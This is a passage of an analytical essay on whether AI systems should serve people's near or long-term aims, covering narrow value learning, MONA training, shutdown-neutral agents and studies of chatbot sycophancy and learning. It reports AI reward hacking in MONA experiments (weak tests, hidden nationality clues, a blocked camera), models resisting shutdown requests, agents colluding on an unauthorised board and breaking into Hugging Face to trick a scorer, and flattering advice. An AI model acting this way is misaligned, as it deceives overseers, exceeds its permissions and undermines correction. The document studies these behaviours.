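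How serious Hanson's objection is depends on why one wants people to decide. It is serious for someone who wants the right answer before anything important changes, because that requires society to wait. Someone who values self-government for its own sake can let people change things in the disorderly way they always have, as long as the AI doesn't choose for them. But MacAskill warns that without any positive vision, people may get whatever markets and rivalry between states produce, which is not obviously something they decided.

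A shorter reflection would help. Hanson himself allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they consider especially important actions. Stocker wonders whether a vast computer could finish the reflection in days, but replies that people would face the same dangers while building it. Handing the reflection to a computer would also defeat the purpose for anyone who thinks people should do the thinking.

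### Supplying goods also steers

Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Supplying certain goods first is also a decision. In Stocker's example, removing the danger of nuclear war might require a global government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to live under either is the kind of question that the reflection is supposed to consider. EA Forum's *Long reflection* mentions cognitive enhancement and space colonisation as similar cases. If reducing risk often means closing off options, it may make little sense to put security in one stage and open-minded reflection in the next.

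Medical goods raise the same problem. One reader who discussed Hanson's objection thought it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease and ageing while forbidding anything that extends life beyond 120 years until people have decided whether they want an ageless society. Many people would want such a treatment as soon as it existed. An AI that gave it to them would supply an immediate good and also do much to settle one of the largest questions about the future.

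One reader objected to Soares more generally that no procedure for letting values develop is neutral, because people choose it by the values they already have. Another replied that Soares wasn't asking for neutrality, only that whoever controls the AI not favour their own present values over other people's, or over the values people might come to hold. This reply seems right. A chairman who sets the order of speakers affects a debate, but we can still tell whether he is trying to fix the result.

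A similar distinction applies to the AI itself. Suppose it has two equally effective cures for cancer and foresees that one would eventually lead to a world of hermits and the other to a world of large cities. Either choice will affect the long run, but the AI could pick the cure that is cheaper or ready sooner and give no weight to which world follows. The duty Yudkowsky described makes more sense as a rule about an AI's reasons than as a ban on distant effects, which no AI could obey. But if the AI foresaw that one cure would lead to tyranny, it would be perverse for it to say nothing. On MacAskill's plan, it would warn people and let them choose.

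### The people who wait

Stocker estimates that 10,000 years of reflection would mean about 500 generations giving up gains of their own for people very far removed from them. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether the living should be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". Herzen comes close to making a case for immediate goods. He thought that an infinitely remote goal was a deception, and that a goal should be closer, "at the very least the labourer's wage, or pleasure in work performed".

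MacAskill anticipated this objection, arguing that humanity may last for billions of years, so spending 10,000 years on reflection is like a person spending a few minutes choosing a career. But that person lives to have the career, while most of the people waiting during a long reflection would die before it ended.

Putting near goods first is a better answer. MacAskill suggested that humanity might deal with poverty and the other worst present problems on the way to the reflection. If an AI had already ended poverty and most disease, the 500 generations would live comfortably and take part in an interesting argument, and Herzen's complaint would be much weaker. It would still apply to anyone who died while others debated whether to allow the treatment that would have saved them.

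### Which people decide

Ord's strategy makes most sense if we view humanity as a single agent with a long life ahead of it. He calls this "the perspective of humanity", and it includes past and future people as well as those alive today. When his interviewers at 80,000 Hours asked whether the long reflection would just look like politics, he agreed that people would fight over it and that current political debate falls far short of what the reflection would need. He defended the perspective as a neglected way of seeing what people would do if they could coordinate, but said nobody should take it all the time.

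Stocker doubts that even well-coordinated people would find one answer. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he thinks some good ways of life exclude others. Athens had broad political participation and Sparta had strict discipline, and no city could have had both in full. MacAskill allows for this by suggesting that people might compromise, with part of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary flourishing and other parts pursuing bliss. They might also divide the universe into 10 billion shares of perhaps a thousand galaxies each and then trade. He worries that if there is a correct answer, many of the owners would miss it.

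Without some such division, a majority could impose its future on everyone else, and the minority would have no more self-government than if an AI had decided for it. Yudkowsky discussed this with a libertarian reader and still preferred to begin with a collective decision. A collective could later vote to let individuals go their own way, but he saw no way to return to collective decisions from a system that began by giving every individual a separate wish. His preference is cautious, but it offers little to people who expect to lose the vote.

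People also might not use the time well. MacAskill's own example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery. This is good evidence that our present answers contain mistakes, but weaker evidence that longer thought would remove them. Stocker suspects that philosophers in a long reflection would defend whatever had made their own society possible, as Aristotle did. *The Long (Self-)Correction* goes further and argues that "long self-correction" better describes what people need, because lack of time to think is not their main problem. Soares is more hopeful, since science has solved many problems that once seemed difficult and people could work without a deadline once the danger had passed.

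Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in control, they will already have avoided most of the worst futures. The greater danger is that things go wrong by accident and such people never get control. Preserving the right of wiser descendants to choose therefore helps least in that case, even though it is the one where help is most needed.

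The argument from standing is mainly a reason not to decide on other people's behalf, so it depends less on who decides or how wisely. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* extends this argument from programmers to everyone now alive, questioning whether today's humans have the moral legitimacy to shape the cosmic future at all. It recommends building AI agents without expansive goals, which are goals that an agent could always serve better by controlling more of the world. This recommendation is closer to the duty Yudkowsky described than the plans of Ord, Soares or MacAskill are. But one restrained AI would achieve little if others were unrestrained, so the paper also recommends a collective effort to restrain them all, which would require some of the coordination that worries Hanson.

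## AI systems built to serve only near aims

One way to build a restrained AI is to have it learn what its user is currently trying to do and leave the user's final ends alone. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, sets out this option, called narrow value learning, in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. The AI learns a person's current subgoals and working preferences. In ambitious value learning, it learns the person's preferences over the very long term well enough to carry on alone. It could keep pursuing the user's goals if the user died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared.

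Suppose Ana asks her assistant to arrange a meeting with a supplier on Tuesday. A narrow assistant learns that she wants the meeting and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. If Tuesday is a public holiday, it tells her, because she would immediately recognise her mistake. An ambitious assistant tries to infer what the meeting is for. If it concludes that Ana works only to pay for a house she doesn't much like, and that she would be happier teaching music in a small town, it drops the meeting, finds her a teaching post and puts the house up for sale. It might be right about her, but she could only find out by living through the change.

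To do its job well, the ambitious assistant has to weigh Ana's welfare against other people's, and what she wants to do with her life against what she enjoys from day to day. People often contradict themselves on such questions. Over longer periods, the assistant would also have to decide which creatures matter and how many people there should be. Christiano says it is unclear how to solve this problem even with unlimited computing power, and he doubts that there is always a single fact about what a person wants. The narrow assistant only has to do as well as a human assistant would, and make improvements that people would reliably accept.

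### What the user would want on reflection

Christiano later wrote that an AI of this general kind should serve its user's "short-term preferences-on-reflection". These are the preferences about the near future that the user would have after thinking things through, and they may differ from what the user says. An assistant that served Ana's preferences on reflection would not book the meeting for the holiday, even though simply obeying her would mean doing so. In the same way, a good friend would hand Fred box B.

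Christiano needs the second half of the phrase because some near wishes make little sense without it. Ana wants to stay in control of her assistant, but she can't always tell whether she is. An assistant that relied only on her present judgment could satisfy her by making her feel in control while it hid things from her.

One reader worried that an AI built to serve only near aims would feed people sweets, since people like the taste and hold back only for long-term reasons. Christiano replied that people rank near outcomes partly by what they lead to, so a person's wish to avoid sweets already counts as a preference about the near future.

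A more serious problem is that the assistant might stop Ana from switching it off because it believes that, on reflection, she would want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people's considered preferences could conflict with letting them correct an AI, and said designers might want to make it accept correction in every case. This brings back some plain obedience, with good reason, because an assistant that has misjudged what Ana wants will probably also misjudge whether she should be able to stop it.

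### How far narrow help could go

Christiano concedes that a clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and that people will eventually want to use those plans. He still thinks narrow value learning could take people further than it first appears, and he gives three reasons.

Some means serve almost any end, and an AI could use its full ability to pursue them. Christiano's examples include staying in effective control of one's AI systems, acquiring resources and understanding the world better. Like Rawls's primary goods, these would be useful to Ana whether she taught music or ran the company. The AI would need a sound concept of control, but it would not have to settle the questions she is torn about, and it could keep consulting her as circumstances changed. One reader pointed out that a means can lose its value, as dollars would if nobody accepted them.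 An AI that had only memorised a list of useful things would keep collecting dollars. One that understood resources in general could adapt, but it may need a rough idea of what Ana will use them for, which would make her longer-run ends relevant again.

An AI could also help Ana deliberate without knowing what she will conclude. If she is considering a career change, it can find a mistake in her budget or put her in touch with people who have made the same change. Mistakes like this defeat what she is trying to do at the time, so the AI can recognise them without understanding her whole life. But people's limitations sometimes protect their thinking. Another reader imagined a man who wants to make himself 100 percent certain that God exists before he thinks any further. He can't, and after more thought he is glad. An AI that granted his wish would have taken away his chance to change his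 mind.

Finally, many small pieces of help may add up to a good long-run plan. Ana might have one assistant check her figures, another draft her letters and a third look for flaws in her ideas. Together they could carry out a plan she couldn't have managed alone, though none had an aim beyond its own task. This works only if Ana notices what the tasks are adding up to, because tasks that each look sensible to her could still lead to an outcome she would never have chosen.

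### Why a short horizon might be safer

Having only near aims might also make an AI less dangerous. Power usually takes time to get and is useful only later, so an agent whose aim ends soon has less to gain from it. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point an hour by doing its job, or spend 10 hours taking over other people's computers and then earn 2 points an hour. Over T hours, the job earns T points and the takeover earns 2 × (T − 10). The takeover earns more only if T is greater than 20, so an agent whose aim ends after 15 hours would do its job, while one that cared about the next thousand years would take over the computers.

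The same thing happens if the agent's aim has no fixed end but later points count for less. Each hour's delay multiplies a point's value by γ, a number below 1 called the discount factor. The agent does better by taking over when 2 × γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, or when γ is above about 0.93.

Some formal results about power and shutdown depend on agents being far-sighted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when the discount factor γ is close to 1. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár. They take any set of rewards under which an agent in a new situation does best by shutting down, and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state that the agent could keep returning to. If γ is high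 enough, shutting down is then no longer best. There can be many such states, so if training is equally likely to produce any of these sets of rewards, most of the resulting agents will avoid shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the last assumption, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it never encountered one in training. This is a good objection to the theorem, but the example with the computers doesn't rely on that assumption. The example's weakness is that its result depends on how quickly the agent can take over the computers. If this took 2 hours instead of 10, it would help the agent whenever its aim lasted more than 4 hours. A short aim is therefore safe only if it ends before the agent could gain power and use it, and faster AI systems need less time for both.

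### Training that looks one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way of shortening the horizon during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its reward for the current step plus all the rewards it can expect later. With MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it learns to maximise only this:

reward for the current step = immediate reward + approval

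The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The agent can therefore contribute to a long plan, but only if the overseer understands how each step helps. A step can earn approval for what it leads to, but the agent doesn't add up its rewards over many steps, so it gains nothing by spending longer on a step than the task needs. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by misleading the overseer about the current step.

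They compared the two kinds of training on three tasks that allowed the agent to cheat over several steps:

| Task | Agent after ordinary training | Agent after MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote tests so simple that bad code passed | Wrote better tests and better code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Hid clues to the nationality in the rewritten text | Decided without using the nationality |
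| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera with one box and scored twice | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the language model avoided the penalty by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's decisions became much less accurate, but the decisions of the model trained with MONA did not. Both models had received the same feedback, so this is good evidence that the shorter horizon caused the difference, though the task had only two steps.

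Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports results for the camera task from the original study's released data. Agents cheated 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training. After MONA, they never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. But the approval in that experiment was perfect, because the researchers had calculated it from a policy that already behaved well. Heath replaced it with approval that a model had learned from examples. The best agent didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It may have needed more training, since Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps and the original agents had about a million. Because it so rarely did the task, the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

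The protection also disappears if the approval depends on how things turn out. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model make the final decision and used the result as the approval for the rewriting step. The agent again learned to pass on the nationality. The overseer must therefore judge each step in advance. Even then, MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

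### Agents that do not care when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that may have distant aims but have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It always picks whichever of two one-hour runs lets it achieve more, but it picks at random between a one-hour run and a two-hour run, however much more it could achieve in the longer one.

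Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent would act as if it couldn't affect how likely it was to run for any given length of time, rather than resist shutdown half the time. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 2 units of its goal if people stop it early and 4 if they stop it late, and there is a 10 percent chance that they stop it late. Disabling the off switch would raise that chance to 90 percent but reduce what the agent achieves by 1 unit in either case.

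| Choice | Ordinary agent's score | Thornley's agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Disable the switch | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Thornley's agent leaves its off switch alone, even if its goal is to make paperclips, whereas an ordinary agent disables the switch. It could work on a cancer cure that takes thirty years, but it would not give up any progress on the cure to make sure it was still running at the end.

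Researchers train such an agent by putting it in the same small world many times, with no memory of earlier rounds, and reducing the reward for run lengths it has chosen often. With two lengths and typical settings, repeating the first choice in the second round multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent that can't remember its last choice does best by choosing at random.

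In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. found that this worked for simple agents collecting coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then tested more advanced agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, using grids the agents had not seen in training. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length of its run, and neutrality as how evenly it chose between run lengths. The grid agents scored about 0.75 on both measures, and scored 11 to 18 percent higher on usefulness than agents trained in the usual way. A language model choosing between written options scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

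A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a harder test, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability that they would pay from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model, but an agent that fitted Thornley's theory would never pay.

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score does not reflect a serious drawback. If pressing a button makes a run longer, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand times as many coins. Longer runs are often better because an agent can do more good in them. Cullen and colleagues accept that the total number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But an agent trained to maximise that total would prefer longer runs, and so might resist shutdown.

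Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary. An agent that cared about people would treat an urgent request to stop as a sign that carrying on could do harm. He compares such an agent to his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on walks but drops it when told to. That may be true of an agent that has learned to care what people want. Thornley intends his proposal as a further safeguard in case an agent hasn't learned this.

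### Short tasks and drastic measures

Current models sometimes ignore a request to stop even when they have nearly finished their task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of coding and computer tasks and gave seven models a way to check that the requests were genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop between 0.8 and 3.6 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. In 12 to 26 percent of these failures, the model put the task first. On one set of software problems, models justified another 14 percent of failures by saying they were nearly finished, and failures were more common late in the task. One model confirmed that a request was genuine, then asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted its work.

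Models also expressed doubt about some of the requests, and their stated reasons may not be the real ones. Still, these results suggest that an unfinished task may be enough to make an agent resist shutdown, even if it has no aim of running forever. But a model that seeks another minute to submit its work is much less worrying than one that seeks to run indefinitely.

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for the AI evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded from the agents' written reasoning that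 the most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Each agent had a limited task, yet the group spent days gaining access to systems it had no permission to use.

This is strong evidence that a bounded task doesn't make an AI safe, but weaker evidence that a short horizon doesn't. An agent's aims can outlast its task, and nobody had trained these agents to look only one step ahead. Some deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others, which suggests that they put something ahead of their own survival and is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. But an agent that cared only about its score might also have joined the break-in if it expected to use the information before its run ended.

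### Cures for cancer and far-sighted rivals

An AI that looks one step ahead can't plan a thirty-year search for a cancer cure on its own. Researchers could do the long-range planning themselves and have narrow assistants help with each experiment. With MONA, they could reward the AI for proposing experiments they thought promising. But they would then miss plans whose value they couldn't see, and one of those might have led to a cure. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make it difficult or impossible to learn a move like "Move 37", which the AI system AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant.

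Developers who want the best results therefore have a reason to train far-sighted systems. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes training a coding agent on long runs and rewarding it based on whether its final program passes the tests. This is nearly the opposite of MONA, because the reward depends on the outcome rather than on an overseer's opinion of each step. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they consider too weak to need it.

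A company that used only short-sighted AI could fall behind. In the earlier example, the agent that took over the computers would have 1,980 points after 1,000 hours, while the one that did its job would have 1,000. Christiano answers that a narrow AI could use all its ingenuity to acquire resources for its user, so it need not be at a serious disadvantage. But the short horizon was supposed to make AI safer by removing its reason to seek power. If the AI seeks power on its user's behalf, safety depends on whether it has correctly learned what keeping the user in control means. Christiano later said that an agent trained only by narrow value learning would probably not be both safe and competitive, and that he saw the method mainly as one step in training a more capable AI.

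## Present requests and later interests in today's AI assistants

MONA depends on an overseer who can foresee where each step will lead, but people who rate a chatbot's answer often don't consider its later effects. Suppose Ben asks an AI assistant for the solutions to algebra homework due the next morning. It supplies them, he copies them out, and he clicks the thumbs-up button. He later does badly in the exam and wishes the assistant had made him do the work.

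Ben wanted to pass the exam all along, and passing is an immediate good just as a cancer cure is. That good conflicts with a request he made late one evening. If someone had reminded him of the exam, he might have taken the request back, in which case his wish in June was close to what he wanted that night. Or he might have said that he knew about the exam and wanted to go to bed.

### What a rating leaves out

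Developers commonly train assistants on a reward fitted to people's judgments, called a preference model, and *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* objects that these judgments mostly record what people like at the time. Suppose Ben would give the bare solutions 8 out of 10 tonight and a patient explanation 6, but after the exam he would give them 2 and 7. An assistant trained on tonight's ratings will learn to hand over the solutions. Its developers could instead score each response like this:

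score = tonight's rating + w × later rating

The explanation then scores higher whenever w is greater than 0.4. The numbers are invented, but the paper asks developers to balance objectives over different lengths of time. To do this for Ben, they would have to choose w and wait until June for the second rating. By then his teacher, friends and health would also have affected his marks, so it would be hard to tell how much the assistant had contributed.

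Looking further ahead doesn't help if developers measure the wrong thing. The designers of early recommender systems, which choose what people see online, maximised clicks and views. Later designers aimed for long-term value but mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. By that measure, an AI assistant would look successful even if a student came back every night because he had never learned algebra.

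*Alignment Myopia* surveys other people's research, and it doesn't attribute all the harms it lists to training on ratings. It also acknowledges that assistants do people lasting good. For example, someone who uses an AI to rehearse a difficult conversation may be more confident in the real one. Experiments would have to determine how often users' approval conflicts with their later interests.

### Practice marks and exam marks

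The trial closest to Ben's case, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly a thousand pupils in Turkish high-school mathematics classes in the autumn of 2023. Teachers first reviewed an earlier lesson. The researchers had randomly assigned each class to then practise with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutor based on the same model, or without AI. The tutor offered hints that teachers had designed and did not give away solutions. Afterwards the pupils sat an exam without any help. They did this for four topics, with 90 minutes of practice on each.

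| How pupils practised | Practice marks compared with no AI | Exam marks compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127 percent higher | About the same |

Anyone who saw only the practice marks would have recommended the ordinary chatbot over no AI, but the exam results show that this would have been a mistake. Asking the pupils would not have revealed the mistake, because, according to The Hechinger Report, they did not think ChatGPT had made them learn less.

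The tutor's results are more encouraging, since its pupils did best in practice and did no measurably worse in the exam. But they did no better in the exam either, so their practice marks greatly overstated what they had learned.

A later trial found no harm even from ordinary AI tools. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a short test taken afterward without help, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they then wrote without AI were clearer and more relevant to the question.

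The difference between the trials probably comes from what the AI did for the students. In Turkey, the ordinary chatbot could do the work that the pupils were supposed to be practising, whereas the undergraduates mostly asked for explanations. Contractor and Reyes classed about half of the AI users as people who worked with it, and these students kept their gains on the test. About a third had it do the work for them, and any gains in their first essays disappeared when they wrote alone. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more motivated. But the Turkish classes did not choose their tool, and the harm still came from the one that gave away solutions.

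Experienced adults may face the same problem. *Alignment Myopia* cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI were more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. If that is typical, an AI that helps doctors today could make it harder for them to notice its mistakes later.

### Flattery and company

Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may ask an assistant which of them was right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

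The researchers then tested the effects of such answers in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified (set-up described in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

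People who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who had talked to the disapproving one. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated the quality of the answers 9 percent higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13 percent higher.

This is good evidence that people like agreeable advice and are influenced by it, but weaker evidence that the advice was bad for them. The disapproving model criticised people whatever they had done, and some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. Because there was no neutral model, we can't tell whether approval made people stubborn or criticism made them contrite. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also didn't ask participants a month later which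 advice they were glad to have had. It is easier to say that the approving advice was wrong in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves as someone Reddit readers had found at fault in a conflict. Approval made them 21 and 28 percent less willing to repair the relationship.

People also use chatbots for company. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two styles of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. On average, participants ended very slightly less lonely, though they also socialised very slightly less. Those who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally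 dependent on it, even after accounting for their scores at the start.

The researchers did not control how long people talked, so the finding about heavy users may have arisen because lonely people talked more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the small average changes. Conversation topics were randomly assigned, and people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot. A developer who steered users away from personal subjects might therefore reduce loneliness but increase dependence.

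### Approval before regret

None of these trials measured how people later felt about what they had asked for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for signs of regret in real use. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The models looked for three risks: that a user would come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the AI, or let it take over decisions that depended on the user's own values.

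Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 percent of those about software. Most conversations showed no sign of harm, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried a severe risk of false beliefs. These figures are rough. The AI's labels were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

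In a few conversations, the harm had already happened. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The researchers found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018 percent of conversations, but they would have missed anyone who regretted a message and never returned to say so.

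They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The rate was well below average where people had already acted against their values, often with regret, but above average where people had come to believe something false because of the AI.

So even a later rating can mislead. Ben will find out from the exam in June that he can't do algebra. But someone whom an AI has convinced that the neighbours are spying on them may still be grateful a year later. To judge whether the AI helped this person, we have to ask what they would say if they knew the truth, which is the first of the four conditions in CEV.

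High ratings for risky conversations don't prove that training makes assistants worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 responses to each, and let the preference model pick. The responses it picked took over the user's judgment about as often as responses picked at random. On this evidence, the preference model neither causes nor corrects the problem that *Alignment Myopia* describes. The AI that graded the responses was also unreliable, since it sometimes passed advice only because the response added something like "but you know best".

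### What developers tell their assistants

The companies that make assistants say they want more than quick approval. In the terms of Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Ben's immediate desire is to get the solutions and his final goal is to pass the exam. His autonomy is his right to decide how he spends the evening, and his wellbeing is how his life is going more generally. The constitution accepts that people will rely on Claude, provided they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a program may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it. If they have said they want to learn, Claude should take that into account. The constitution also warns against lecturing people or being paternalistic.

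OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, takes a similar position. The October 2025 version tells models to help users instead of flattering them, and to support users' relationships with other people even when a user treats the AI as a companion.

These documents describe the companies' aims, which their models may not meet. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they aren't evidence of how well it works. The constitution also doesn't settle whether an assistant should explain the algebra to Ben, which would serve his final goal, or give him what he asked for, which would respect his autonomy.

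### Guidance that the user has authorised

How an assistant should weigh a present request against a user's later interests may depend on who set the goal. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build AI that helps people flourish as well as avoiding harm, much as psychologists came to study wellbeing as well as mental illness. They describe their goals as more pragmatic and immediate than those of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). They want individuals and communities to decide for themselves what an AI should aim for, so that it doesn't impose one idea of the good life.

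They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises an AI to help align their immediate actions with their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those goals or enforces them on the user's behalf.

Suppose Ben told his assistant in September to give him hints and never solutions, however much he begged, and tonight he begs for a solution. If the assistant refuses, it is giving him guidance he consented to. But he is also trying to withdraw that consent, and the distinction between guidance with and without consent doesn't settle whether his September choice or tonight's should prevail. If he can change the setting in a second, it will hardly protect him. If he can't change it until June, the assistant will be enforcing a rule he now rejects. A setting that took a day to change might be a fair compromise, since it would prevent most late-night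 lapses and still leave him in charge.

Now suppose Ben never mentioned hints. If the assistant refuses to give him the solutions, it is imposing a goal on him, even though he does want to pass. Most users are probably in this position, because few people tell a chatbot their higher goals. Laukkonen and colleagues would let people choose between an AI that simply follows instructions and one that fosters their long-term development. But developers still have to choose the default, and many users will never change it.

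Consent is also worth less when people don't know what they are agreeing to. A Turkish pupil who chose the ordinary chatbot, believing it did no harm, would have been like Fred when he asked for box A. Telling pupils about the exam results would be an easy remedy. Some people may not need to be told, since the undergraduates who had used AI estimated its effect on their test scores fairly accurately. For others, being told may not be enough. In one of the experiments on flattery, people who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought a human had written it, but the reply influenced both groups equally.

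Nobody asked the Turkish pupils which tool they wanted, and this seems acceptable. A teacher who withholds the answers has an authority over the lesson that a chatbot company lacks. An adult who wants to know the monthly payment on a loan may also have no interest in learning the formula. As Sharma and colleagues observe, people who use GPS lose nothing important if they can no longer navigate by the stars.

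### Paternalism and indulgence

An assistant that overrides people's requests for their own good can be accused of paternalism. It may be wrong about them, as the ambitious assistant might have been about Ana and the music school. *Alignment Myopia* concedes that standards of wellbeing vary between cultures, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could end up applying one standard to all of them. Sharma and colleagues go further and argue that an AI may disempower people if it substitutes its own values for theirs, even if it means well.

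The opposite charge is that assistants are too indulgent. An assistant that does whatever people ask may leave them less capable and more dependent, and its compliance isn't neutral if its developers trained it to please users.

Refusing to flatter someone is hardly paternalistic. Someone who asks "was I wrong?" generally wants an outside opinion, and participants in the experiments often described the flattering model as objective or fair. The model therefore failed to give them what they were asking for at the time, regardless of what they thought later. An honest answer doesn't override anyone's choice, and an assistant can comfort a person who only wants comfort without telling them they were right.

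The charge is much stronger when people use a chatbot for company. A lonely adult who enjoys an hour's conversation every evening knows roughly what they are getting, and the evidence that long conversations harm people is only correlational. An assistant that cut them off after ten minutes would take away something they enjoy for an uncertain benefit. Encouraging them to spend time with other people, as the Model Spec recommends, seems more proportionate. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come before concerns about their independence.

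Ben's case is in between. The evidence that solutions harm learning comes from a randomised trial, and hearing about it would barely inconvenience him. The assistant could mention the exam, offer to work through the first problem with him, and give him the solutions if he still wanted them. This would be neither very paternalistic nor very indulgent. But if he turns down the offer every night, he will still do badly in June, and he may then feel that the assistant should have been firmer.

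A firmer assistant might not help him, because he could switch to one that supplied the solutions without comment. People say they are more likely to return to an AI that agrees with them, so a company that looks after its users' later interests may lose them to one that doesn't. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will eliminate flattery, and suggest that regulators require companies to test for it before releasing a model. A similar test for homework help would have to measure what pupils can do once they no longer have the AI.

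## Present people's welfare against the long future

Ben can weigh his evening against his exam himself because both benefits go to him. It is harder to compare benefits that go to different people. For example, an AI company may have to choose between hurrying, which may save patients who would otherwise die next year, and taking its time, which may protect people who will live centuries from now. To compare the two, we first need to know whether a benefit counts for more because it comes sooner.

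### Four reasons to prefer the sooner cure

If we had to choose between funding a cure that will save 1,000 people this year and one that will save 1,000 people a century from now, most of us would probably fund the first. We could have at least four reasons. We might care less about what happens later simply because it happens later, which economists call pure time preference. We might doubt that the second cure will do any good, because by then someone may have found a better one or humanity may have died out. We might expect people to be much richer in a century, and so to need our help less. Or we might think we owe more to people who already exist than to people who may never be born.

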